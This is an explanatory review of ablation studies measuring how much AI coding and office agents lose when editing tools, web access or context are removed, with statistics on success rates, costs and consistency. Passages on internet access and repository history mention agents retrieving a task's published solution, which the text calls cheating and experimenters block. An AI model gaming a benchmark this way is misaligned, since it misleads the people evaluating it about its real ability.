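# How much AI agents lose when their tools, internet access or context are restricted

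## What gets restricted, and how the loss is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run programs or fetch web pages, then reads the results and decides what to do next. People who build and test agents often restrict them. They cut network access so that an agent can't look up a benchmark's answers, remove tools to save money, or confine an agent for security. People commonly assume that an agent with less to work with gets less done. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing one component, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use coding, cybersecurity and research tasks. Their results range from heavy losses to slight gains, partly because the experimenters removed different things and measured the loss in different ways.

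### An agent at work on one bug

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a website that lets a user log in when the password field is empty. A language model can only produce text, so it cannot fix the site by itself. It needs a harness, the software that offers it tools, runs its calls and controls which history the model receives. A tool is a named operation with a description and a set of arguments. The model writes a request to read the files that handle logins. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the history and returns the history to the model. The model then requests an edit, then a test run, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. At the end, a grader checks, among other things, that the site now rejects an empty password.

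Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a typical harness for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. It has tools to read, write, edit, list, find and search files, and to fetch web pages. It also has bash, the command line of most Linux systems, which lets an agent run almost any program on the machine.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and providers charge by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one time. The tool descriptions, the bug report, every opened file and every test's output all take up space in it. Fan and colleagues tried windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* warns that an agent with many tools or many turns can run out of room before it finishes.

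### Interface and access

An interface restriction removes one way of doing something but leaves another. If an experimenter deletes the edit tool from the login task but leaves bash, the agent can still change the file with a shell command or a few lines of Python. An access restriction removes something the agent cannot otherwise reach, such as when the repair depends on a library's documentation that exists only on the web and the experimenter cuts the network. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of tool use, describes the extreme case of benchmarks with every question written around a particular tool. A model without that tool scores far lower because it lacks a necessary component, so its score is a poor measure of its skill.

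The most common interface restriction in the literature is bash-only, in which the agent acts mainly through shell commands. Studies differ in which other tools they keep. Fan and colleagues removed every file, search and web tool and kept only bash and two auxiliary tools, one for updating a plan and one for recalling old output. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, kept the tools for reading and searching files and removed only the editing tools. Removing a tool also removes any checks built into it. The editing tools in Fan and colleagues' harness prevent the agent from overwriting a file it has not read, and they check Python code for errors after each edit. Because bash does neither and the instructions to the model also change, Fan and colleagues present their comparison as one between two complete interfaces.

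The kind of restriction depends on what the agent can still do, so the name of the missing tool can mislead. Removing a web-fetching tool is an interface restriction if the shell can still download pages, and an access restriction if the machine has no connection. On coding benchmarks, internet access may give the agent the answer itself. Fan and colleagues gave their agents no web search because their tasks came from public GitHub issues, where a search could turn up the published repair. Answer retrieval means finding a task's published solution instead of working it out. When a restriction blocks answer retrieval, the drop in score includes points the agent would have gained by cheating, along with any loss of ability.

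Experimenters also differ in how firmly they enforce a ban. Some make a tool impossible to call (hard enforcement), while others only tell the model not to call it (soft enforcement). Yang and colleagues had to use both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let them disallow individual tools at launch. OpenAI's Codex CLI had no switch for its file-patching tool, so they put an instruction in the prompt. The instruction mostly worked. In the logs they audited, unrestricted Codex runs contained 344 patching events, compared with 7 in bash-only runs and 4 in runs limited to a single code-execution tool. These counts include only explicit calls, so they would miss an agent that edited the file through the shell instead, though an interface restriction permits that anyway.

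### Why a missing tool can cost nothing, or even help

An agent with a general-purpose shell has many ways to work around the loss of another tool. Losing the edit tool may then add only a few steps, or none, but it may also set the agent back further, because shell commands are easy to get wrong. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on phones, compares two runs of the same model on a task that involved saving a note. Both runs succeeded, but the agent with a file-writing tool saved the note in one call, while the agent with only bash spent ten steps recovering from an error caused by a single apostrophe in the text. In another pair of runs, the bash-only agent failed the task because of similar quoting errors.

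Giving an agent more tools also has drawbacks, partly because each definition takes up context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) counts about 55,000 tokens of definitions for 58 tools from five common services, all loaded before the agent reads its task. Models also become markedly worse at picking the right tool once they have 30 to 50 to choose from, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. When Anthropic let its models look up definitions on demand instead of loading them all, accuracy in its internal tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The models could still reach every tool, so the results support loading fewer definitions at once more than they support removing tools. Anthropic recommends the feature from about ten tools upwards, so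 a coding harness with eight falls just short of that range.

Tool calls also fail. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which tested agents on office work, reports that between 88% and 93% of calls succeeded with four of its tool interfaces. At 14 calls per task, that means about one or two failures in a typical run. On both of the study's benchmarks, calls failed most often with another interface, in which the agent writes programs that call its tools. Bash and dedicated tools had similar failure rates, but on one benchmark bash more than halved the tokens used for tool calls, from 19,600 per task to 9,000. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving web-browsing agents extra tools generally increased token use, most of all when the tool library was very large.

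Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, proposed that the act of calling tools carries a cost in accuracy too, which they named the tool-use tax. They took school arithmetic problems, added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant, and compared a model reasoning in plain text with the same model using a calculator. Between the two they placed a pair of intermediate set-ups. In one, the model had to write in the format of tool calls but had no tools. In the other it could make calls, but each call returned an empty placeholder. The differences between neighbouring set-ups then add up to the whole gap:

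Accuracy with tools − accuracy without = format effect + protocol effect + tool gain

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 85.4% accuracy with plain reasoning. The format lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points and the calling protocol by 54.2, while the working calculator raised it by only 21.4. The model therefore scored 33.4 points lower with a calculator than without one. The larger Qwen3-32B lost 15.6 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.1. On questions that required combining facts from several passages of text, the three models lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

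Zhang and colleagues attribute how little the calculator helped to what they call capability overlap. They looked at the arithmetic problems that a model got right with the working calculator but wrong with the placeholder, which seem to be the calculator's successes. The model had already solved 90% to 95% of them with plain reasoning. A tool that duplicates what the model can already do helps little, and using it still adds overhead.

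The protocol effect may be overstated. A model that sends a sum to a calculator and gets nothing back may do worse than one that never used the calculator, so some of the 54 points could be damage from the placeholder, which the working calculator then undoes. The net loss does not depend on this. The tax also isn't fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to stop Qwen3-4B from ending its tool loop too early, and the model's accuracy with tools on held-out problems rose from 50.6% to 69.1%.

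A bigger doubt is whether these results apply to coding agents. The models were small and could answer the questions without tools, whereas no model can repair a repository without some way to access it. The reasoning about surplus tools does still apply. If a shell already reads, searches and writes files, dedicated tools for those jobs overlap with it, and removing them may do little harm. Yang and colleagues make this argument, but they describe the tax as the burden of including a tool's definition in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy lost to the calling procedure, so their result is not evidence for the effect that Yang and colleagues describe.

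### Ways of counting the loss

Success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that the agent completes. The drop in percentage points is the unrestricted rate minus the restricted rate, and the retained share is the restricted rate divided by the unrestricted rate. These two measures can rank agents differently. If one agent falls from 60% to 48% and another from 20% to 8%, both drop 12 points, but the first retains 80% of its success rate and the second 40%.

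Neither figure isolates what the agent won back by working around the restriction. For that one needs the recovered share, the part of the expected loss that a workaround avoids:

Recovered share = (restricted score − score with no workaround) ÷ (full score − score with no workaround)

The formula has a precedent in research on training strong models with labels from a weaker model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a measure of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", and credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023).

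The recovered share is hard to calculate because experimenters rarely observe the score with no workaround. To obtain that score in the login example, they would have to delete the edit tool and also stop the agent from changing files through bash. But the agent needs bash to run the tests, so blocking it would lower the score for a second reason. If bash stays available, the agent can still reach the file. Counting workarounds in the logs doesn't provide the missing score either, since an agent that used one might have succeeded another way. Most studies therefore report the restricted score and leave the recovered share unknown.

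A restriction can change an agent's costs as well as its success rate. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that costs varied across their tool sets while pass rates stayed nearly level. Tokens or dollars per task capture this, but they can make an agent that gives up early look efficient. If an unrestricted agent spends $1.00 per task and solves 60%, each solved task costs $1.67. A restricted agent that spends $0.90 per task and solves 48% costs 10% less per task, but each solved task costs about $1.88.

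The measured loss also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. An agent's results vary from run to run, so Anthropic's guide distinguishes the average success rate of a single attempt from the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@k. Suppose a restriction lowers an agent's chance of success on a task from 75% to 50% per attempt. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 98% to 88%, which is the relevant figure for someone looking for a single software vulnerability. The chance that all three succeed falls from 42% to 13%, which matters more to someone running an unattended service.

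### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts each of 100 coding tasks twice, once with all its tools and once without its editing tools.

| | Restricted agent solves | Restricted agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent solves | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Full agent fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The drop is 60 − 48 = 12 points and the retained share is 48 ÷ 60 = 80%. The recovered share also depends on how many tasks an agent with no workaround would have solved, which the table does not include. If that number is 30, the recovered share is (48 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 60%. If it is 40, the recovered share is 40%. If it is 0, the recovered share is 80%, the same as the retained share.

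The exact McNemar test, which Fan and colleagues also use, is the usual way to check whether a difference between paired results, such as this 12-point drop, could be due to chance. It excludes the 44 tasks that both agents solve and the 36 that neither solves, because they do not favour either side. The remaining 20 tasks split 16 to 4. If the editing tools made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains this by comparison with a fair coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 6,196 contain four heads or fewer. Doubling that number to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 12,392 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.012, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 85 experiments.

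The pairing matters here because treating the totals, 60 and 48 out of 100, as two unrelated samples would give a p of about 0.09, which might be considered inconclusive. The paired test depends on the number of disagreements and their direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with only 20 instances in which the disagreements split 8 to 1, giving a p of about 0.04.

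Even when p is small, the size of the drop can be uncertain. In the invented example, the 95% range runs from roughly 4 to 20 points. The four tasks in the table where the agent did better without the editing tools do not show that the tools did harm, because two runs of the same unrestricted agent would also disagree on some tasks. To account for this variation, Yang and colleagues run each task three times under each condition and compare the averages task by task. Hardware also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A drop of a few points between experiments on different hardware may therefore have nothing to do with tools.

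### Floors, ceilings and outdated prompts

Some experiments could hardly have found a loss because their tasks were too easy. An unrestricted agent that solves nearly every task may have ability to spare, so a moderate restriction may not lower its score, which is called a ceiling effect. On the computation tasks that Yang and colleagues wrote for their study, Claude Code passed 92 of 93 with every set of tools. This shows that the restrictions were harmless for tasks of that difficulty, but not whether they would be for harder ones.

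A floor effect is the opposite case. An agent that solves 3 tasks in 100 cannot drop by more than 3 points, so a weak model may seem robust only because its score was already low. Each task gained or lost under the restriction also changes its retained share by about 33 percentage points. Both floors and ceilings leave few disagreements for the McNemar test. With five disagreements, even a 5-to-0 split gives p ≈ 0.06, and a result below the customary 0.05 requires at least 6 to 0.

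Finally, the measured loss depends on what the prompt says about the missing tool. If the experimenter removes the edit tool from both the harness and the instructions, the agent can plan without it from the first step. If the instructions still list the tool, the agent may use part of its budget calling it, getting errors and working out what happened. The score then reflects both the missing tool and the false instructions. One cyber test deliberately kept naming removed tools in its prompts, which is a sensible way to study how agents cope with a sudden outage but tends to overstate what the tool itself was worth. Some agents call missing tools even when the prompt is correct. The smallest model in Fan and colleagues' experiments kept calling file tools that its bash-only harness no longer had, a habit they trace to its training.

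## Taking editing tools away from coding agents that keep a shell or code runner

Taking away an agent's editing tools while leaving it a shell restricts its interface, and developers have disagreed about how much this hurts its performance. Since 2024 they have made three recommendations that cannot all be right in every setting: building special tools for the agent, giving it only bash, and giving it one tool that runs code.

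### From special tools to a bare shell

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued for giving coding agents special tools. They tested agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from 12 Python packages. The agent receives an issue and a copy of the repository, and it succeeds if its changes pass the tests. They wrote commands for searching the code, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines, and the editor rejected changes that broke the syntax. With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in a subset called SWE-bench Lite, a reported 10.7 percentage points more than an agent with only the Linux shell.

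That figure also includes the effect of a demonstration, a worked example of an agent solving a task, which was in SWE-agent's prompt but not the shell agent's. Adding a demonstration raised the shell agent's score from 7.3% to 11.0% and narrowed the gap to 7.0 points. When neither agent had one, SWE-agent scored 16.3% and the shell agent 7.3%, a gap of 9.0 points. The tools therefore added about 7 to 9 points. Losing them is still a heavy loss, since the shell agent kept 61% of SWE-agent's score when both had a demonstration and 45% when neither did.

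Most of the benefit seems to have come from the editor. When the team removed only the edit command, the success rate fell to 10.3%, about the same as the shell agent achieved with a demonstration. The agent then had to overwrite whole files or use *sed*, a search-and-replace utility that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method showed it the result. Removing the search commands lowered the rate by only 2.3 points, to 15.7%. Replacing them with a tool that showed matches one at a time lowered it more, to 12.0%, because the agent tended to page through every match.

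Even with the special editor, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks included at least one failed edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after a single failure.

The same research team later dropped the special tools. Its *mini-swe-agent* has about 100 lines of code and bash as its only tool, according to the project's page on PyPI, the main Python package index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% with it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. The developers say models have become capable enough to do without much of the earlier tooling, and they now recommend the small agent as the default.

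The model, the tasks and the harness all changed between the 18% and 74% results, so the rise does not measure the effect of editing tools. SWE-bench runs a leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. This allows a fair comparison of models, but the leaderboard has no matching run with editing tools. Even scores from the agent's first and second major versions may not be comparable, because the two versions pass commands to the shell differently. Bash alone is evidently enough for a high score, but these results do not show whether an editor would raise it further.

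The case for a single code-execution tool came from industry. According to Yang, Yu and Desell, Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare reported that models used about 98% to 99% fewer tokens when they wrote programs to call outside services, such as Google Drive and Salesforce, instead of calling each service through its own tool. Neither company tested the idea on a coding benchmark or on the file tools inside a coding agent.

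### Three tool sets on the same tasks

Yang, Yu and Desell put the three recommendations into one experiment. They ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each under three conditions:

- In the full condition, the agent kept its default tools, including those for reading, searching and editing files and for running shell commands.
- In the bash-only condition, it kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching, but lost the editing tools.
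- In the code-only condition, it lost every built-in tool and received a single one, `execute_code`, which runs Python or bash in a session that persists from one call to the next.

Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 repository tasks, three times under each condition. In the computation tasks, the agent has to produce a result such as a cleaned dataset or the output of an algorithm, and a hidden program grades the files the agent leaves. The repository tasks come from SWE-bench, and half involve Django and Sphinx while the rest involve scientific packages such as scikit-learn and matplotlib.

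Because a repository's version history can contain the published fix, the researchers collapsed the history into a single commit before each run and deleted the references and logs that led to other versions. An agent could then no longer find the fix with a command such as `git log`, although it might still reproduce a public fix from its training data. After the agent stopped, the researchers undid any changes it had made to the test files used for grading, and only then added the grading tests. They also rebuilt the working directory between conditions so that nothing carried over.

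Codex was only instructed not to use its patching tool, so its results depend on whether the model complied. The researchers checked 110 logs from the repository tasks, all from the first of the three rounds, and found only a few patching events under code-only, mostly from one scikit-learn task. This suggests that the model mostly complied, but does not guarantee it.

Success rates differed by no more than three percentage points across the tool sets, for both agents and both kinds of task. Costs differed more. The table compares the code-only condition with the cheaper of the other two, which was bash-only on the computation tasks and the full tool set on the repository tasks.

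| Tasks and agent | Success rate, points | p | Cost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | 0.74 | −24.6% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 | 0.10 | −6.7% | 0.25 |
| Repository, Claude Code | −1.7 | 0.47 | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| Repository, Codex | +0.3 | 0.70 | −19.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between two conditions and checks whether the differences tend to go in the same direction. Only two of the four cost differences are statistically significant, and both are savings. The 14.4% increase for Claude Code could be due to chance.

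These costs also depend on how the researchers accounted for caching. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text, so a run's bill depends partly on what ran before it. The researchers found no documented way to switch the cache off, so they adjusted each run's cost as if at least a typical amount of its opening text had been cached. When they charged every token at full price instead, the two significant savings were 24.4% and 17.8%, so the adjustment hardly changes them.

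The bash-only condition is a narrower restriction than code-only, which removes far more than the editing tools and adds a persistent Python session. Bash-only was cheaper than the full tool set on the computation tasks. But for Codex on the repository tasks, which involve the most editing, it was the most expensive condition, costing 4.8% more than the full tool set (p = 0.0047). Codex's saving came from putting its work through a code runner, not from removing the editors.

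### Where the money went

For Codex on the repository tasks, the saving was almost entirely in input tokens, the text that the model reads. The model was called about 18 times per run with either tool set, but it made 17.1 tool calls under code-only, compared with 22.9 with its full tools. One script could perform several lookups that otherwise took a call each, an effect that Yang, Yu and Desell call batching. They report about 2.5 tool calls per model call in their introduction, but the code-only counts per run give slightly less than one, so the evidence for batching is the work done inside each script rather than that ratio. The longest outputs also shrank. With the full tools, the top 1% of results reached the harness's limit of about 40,000 characters, whereas the corresponding figure under code-only was about 16,700, because the agent wrote scripts that printed only what it needed.

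On the repository tasks, Claude Code's output tokens rose by 39.9% under code-only, an increase well beyond chance. An edit that used to take one call to the editor now required a Python script to find the old text and replace it. Output grew more on tasks where the agent wrote more extra text for its edits (a rank correlation of 0.49). The increase averaged 2,650 tokens on tasks with small patches and 6,378 on tasks with large ones.

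The researchers trace most of the 14.4% gap in cost to failed runs. On the 49 tasks that Claude Code usually solved under every condition, the gap fell to 4.1%, although output was still 44% higher. They conclude that the rest of the gap came from long attempts at tasks that the agent could not solve with any tools. This is plausible, but the 14.4% gap is not significant, and a few expensive tasks strongly affect it, including one where the code-only condition cost $2.33 more. The increase in output is the firmer finding, and it matters to anyone who wants to take the editor away from an agent that does a lot of editing.

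### Six designs from Microsoft

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Microsoft Research and two universities, looked at what else changes when success rates do not. It compared an agent that had only bash with five alternatives. One added simple tools for searching, viewing, creating and editing files. Another added a search assistant that accepts questions in plain English, and a third replaced bash with Python. The fourth added a notepad and the fifth added a list for tracking hypotheses, but neither made much difference. The team tested three models, some weaker than those in the previous study: Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted 65 GitHub issues ten times under each design, for a total of 11,700 runs.

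The researchers tried to keep the agent's abilities the same throughout. For example, the search assistant was the same model running ordinary shell searches, with no special index of the code. They describe the success rates as broadly similar for each model but report no statistical test of this.

The file tools did make the agents more consistent. The study's measure is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task that an agent solved in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

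Consistency = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Consistency can rise while the average success rate stays the same. For example, an agent that solves each of two tasks in half its runs has the same average as one that always solves the first task and never the second, but only the latter reliably solves one of them.

For groups of nine runs, the file tools raised consistency from 0.252 to 0.283 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.266 to 0.280 for Kimi. Qwen, the weakest of the three, went from 0.020 to 0.094. The study's abstract reports this as a 4.7-fold improvement, which makes the gain sound larger than it is because Qwen started so low. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs per task, Qwen's consistency rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a factor of 3.2.

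The likely reason is that the file tools prevented errors. With bash alone, Qwen averaged 1.64 edits that broke the program and 0.96 malformed commands per run. The file tools cut these to 0.19 and 0.01. Its calls to the wrong file or directory rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the stricter tools reported mistakes that bash had let through. The other two models made few such errors even with bash alone. The researchers did not test whether the errors caused the inconsistency.

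Plain-English search helped the agents find relevant files but did not noticeably raise their success rate. A file counted as relevant if it was read in at least three successful runs under every design. Sonnet 4.5 read 57.8% of these files with bash alone and 64.3% with the search assistant, a relative gain of about 11%. The gain was about the same for Qwen and just under 10% for Kimi. All three models also read more irrelevant files, and their final patches were hardly more varied.

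Python-only had the clearest effect on cost. It reduced the average run from 80 steps to 55 for Sonnet, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 77 to 46 for Qwen. Those are cuts of 28% to 40%, slightly below the 41.6% in the abstract, which also gives a 56.3% reduction in tokens. Fewer steps save money because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If the history grows evenly, then:

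Input tokens ≈ number of steps × (task prompt + half the final history)

In a bash-only run, Sonnet wrote and received about 60,000 tokens over 80 steps. Leaving the prompt aside, its context would average about 30,000 tokens per step, for a total of 2.4 million input tokens. With Python, it wrote and received 47,000 tokens over 55 steps, for a total of about 1.3 million input tokens. Doing more in each step can therefore make an agent cost much less even if it writes only slightly less.

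Kimi and Sonnet often combined several operations in one shell command. Separate file tools made them do those operations one at a time, which raised their input tokens by about 20%. Removing the file tools and leaving bash would therefore save these two models about 17% of their input tokens, but their results would be slightly less consistent.

Xu and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 72 more tasks with Qwen and Kimi. The file tools again improved consistency on average, and Python again shortened the runs. But Python did not always save tokens. On debugging tasks, Qwen used about 200,000 more tokens per run with Python than with bash.

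### Terminal agents in office software

Outside software repair, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared an agent that wrote its own code in a terminal, one that operated a web browser, and one that chose from a catalogue of ready-made tools. The test was 729 tasks in business software, such as ordering equipment or updating records. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 72.7% of the tasks at $0.56 each, and the browser agent completed 72.2% at $3.29 each. Their completion rates were also within about a point of each other with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the terminal agent completed 77.5% and the browser agent 68.9%.

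The agents with the tool catalogues scored only 33% to 39%, but they had no terminal, so this does not show that tools do harm. When one of them had to order an iPad, it found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent got its first requests wrong, then tried other addresses until the order went through. In the terms used for coding agents, the catalogue was an access restriction, and the terminal let the agent reach operations missing from the catalogue. The study is good evidence that a terminal can be sufficient, but it did not test taking tools away from an agent that kept its terminal.

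### How small a loss these studies could detect

A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that nothing was lost if the study used too few tasks to detect a real drop. Studies are commonly designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 level, which requires a true drop of about 2.8 times the standard error. In a paired design, where agents attempt the same tasks with and without the editing tools, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

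Yang, Yu and Desell do not report that standard deviation for success rates, but their other figures allow an estimate. On the repository tasks, 74 of Claude Code's 100 tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs, so they contribute no difference. If the success rates under two conditions differ by a half on each of the other 26, the standard deviation is √(0.26 × 0.25) ≈ 0.255 and the standard error is 2.5 points. The smallest drop the study would probably detect is then about 7 points, or about 5 if the rates differ by a third.

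| Study | Tasks and runs per condition | Smallest drop it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Jimenez and colleagues | 300 tasks, one run | about 8 points |
| Yang, Yu and Desell, repository tasks | 100 tasks, three runs | about 5 to 7 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 65 tasks, ten runs | about 4 to 5 points |
| Bechard and colleagues | 729 tasks, one run | about 6 to 7 points |

These figures are rough. Those for the two single-run studies don't account for the pairing of tasks, and doing so would lower them somewhat. The figure for Xu and colleagues assumes that, on most tasks, a model either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It would be higher if a tool set helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

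None of the studies could rule out a loss of 3 points. Claude Code's observed drop of 1.7 points on the repository tasks is compatible with a true drop of 5 points or more. Since it solved roughly half the tasks, a 5-point drop would be about a tenth of its successes. But a loss as large as in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo lost between two fifths and just over half of its successes with the plain shell, would have been unmistakable. The repository tasks left room for such a loss, because Claude Code usually solved 49 of them under every condition. The computation tasks provide less evidence, since both agents solved nearly all of them whatever tools they had.

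The simplest explanation for the change since 2024 is that newer models make fewer mistakes in the shell. Testing this would require removing the same editing tools from both weaker and stronger models.

### What the agents could still do

Every condition in these coding experiments left the agent able to run its own programs, as Yang, Yu and Desell point out about their three tool sets. Xu and colleagues checked this by sampling 100 actions from the Python-only runs. They found that 97 had an equivalent that a bash-only agent could or commonly did perform, and the other three were too broken to interpret. The similar success rates are therefore evidence about different ways of using the same abilities, and do not suggest that an agent could lose code execution without harm.

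Losing the ability to run code would be an access restriction. An agent without it cannot reproduce a bug or check whether its repair works. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo usually began its successful runs by reproducing the bug or finding the code responsible. From about the fifth step, it mostly edited a file and then ran it.

That experiment also included a model that could not take any actions. A search program picked the files that best matched the issue, and the model had to write a patch from them in one attempt. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks this way, compared with 11.0% with a shell and a demonstration. The comparison overstates the value of running code, because the model also lost the chance to look for other files or revise its patch. A cleaner test would remove only the ability to run programs, so the agent could still read, search and edit files but would not see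 any test results.

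## The same removal across weaker and stronger models

If newer models lose less without editing tools because they handle the shell better, then removing those tools should hurt a weak model more than a strong one. Fan and colleagues tested this with four models in the same harness. Three are from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger models within a family are usually more capable. The fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5, is from the French company Mistral AI and has 128 billion parameters.

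### One harness, four models

Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the agent must complete a whole job on the command line. It attempted every task once with all its tools and once in a bash-only setup. The planning tool, the 128,000-token context window and the 300-step limit were the same in both setups. The last column of the table gives the result of the exact McNemar test, corrected for multiple comparisons.

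| Benchmark and model | All tools | Bash-only | Difference, points | Retained share | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0 | 40% | Yes |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | 96% | No |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6 | 105% | Yes |
| SWE-bench, Mistral | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2 | 66% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1 | 25% | Yes |
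| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | 84% | No |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | 113% | No |
| Terminal-Bench, Mistral | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | 118% | No |

Within the Nemotron family, larger models lost less on both benchmarks. The smallest model lost most of its successes, the middle one lost few, and the largest did slightly better with only a shell.

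The largest model's gain on SWE-bench is significant, but it depends on which run is the baseline. With all its tools and the same context window, the 550B model scored between 65.2% and 67.4% under four different methods of trimming its history. Its bash-only score is only 2 points above the best of these, so it is safer to conclude that the model lost nothing when restricted to bash. On Terminal-Bench, the gains of the 550B model and Mistral amount to five and six tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. The 30B model's fall from 12 solved tasks to 3 is harder to attribute to chance.

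Mistral does not fit the pattern of stronger models losing less. It had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models when it had all its tools, but it lost more points than any other model after the removal. The 30B model lost a larger share of its successes than Mistral did, but if the pattern held, Mistral would have lost the smallest share of the four.

### What the models did with only a shell

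The 30B model often failed before its skill with the shell mattered. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after it called file tools that had been removed, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. A harness that translated a request to read a file into the matching shell command would have avoided much of this. The model also did worse when Fan and colleagues removed only the planning tool and its instructions. Its SWE-bench score fell to 13.6%, almost as far as it fell without the file tools.

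The 120B model kept most of its successes but took more turns. Its average run grew from 77 turns to 101 on SWE-bench and from 70 to 96 on Terminal-Bench, where its cost per task rose from $0.28 to $0.41.

The 550B model did more with each command. Its tool calls on SWE-bench fell from 98 to 67 per task, and its cost from $2.33 to $1.11. Its largest edit in a typical run tripled from 18 lines to 54, and it re-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. Fan and colleagues conclude that it packed several small operations into one command or script. All four models re-edited files less often with only bash, including the 30B model, which seldom edited anything, so fewer re-edits alone don't show skill. The larger edits are better evidence, because the other three models' edits stayed about the same size or shrank.

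Agents doing office work show a similar tendency. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, 16.2% of calls on one benchmark exactly repeated an earlier call when the agent had only dedicated tools, compared with 0.3% when it had only bash. This is probably because one shell command can contain a loop, so some of the repetition may have moved inside the command rather than disappeared.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label what the agent was doing at each step, and its labels matched human annotators' labels about 94% of the time. The researchers used GPT-5.5's labels to count the SWE-bench runs that ended without a code edit. Combining those counts with the success rates shows where the losses arose.

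| Model | Runs with an edit, all tools | Runs with an edit, bash-only | Solved if edited, all tools | Solved if edited, bash-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 72% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Nemotron 120B | 76% | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| Nemotron 550B | 98% | 98% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral | 99% | 67% | 69% | 67% |

Once a model had edited the code, its chance of solving the task was about the same with either set of tools. The two large losses came from runs in which the model never edited the code. If Mistral had edited as often as before and solved 67% of the runs with an edit, it would have lost about 2 points instead of 23. This calculation may make the shell look better than it is, since the runs that reached an edit may have been on easier tasks.

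The table also helps separate the effect of losing the editing tools from the effect of losing their built-in checks. Those checks run only when an agent edits a file, so losing them cannot explain why a third of Mistral's runs contained no edits.

### Strength against skill with the remaining tool

With fewer tools, Mistral failed to find the right file in 41.4% of its unsolved SWE-bench tasks (about 113 tasks), up from 16.0% (about 25 tasks) with all its tools. Unlike the 30B model, it did not stop early. Its median run was 47 turns, compared with 53 with all its tools.

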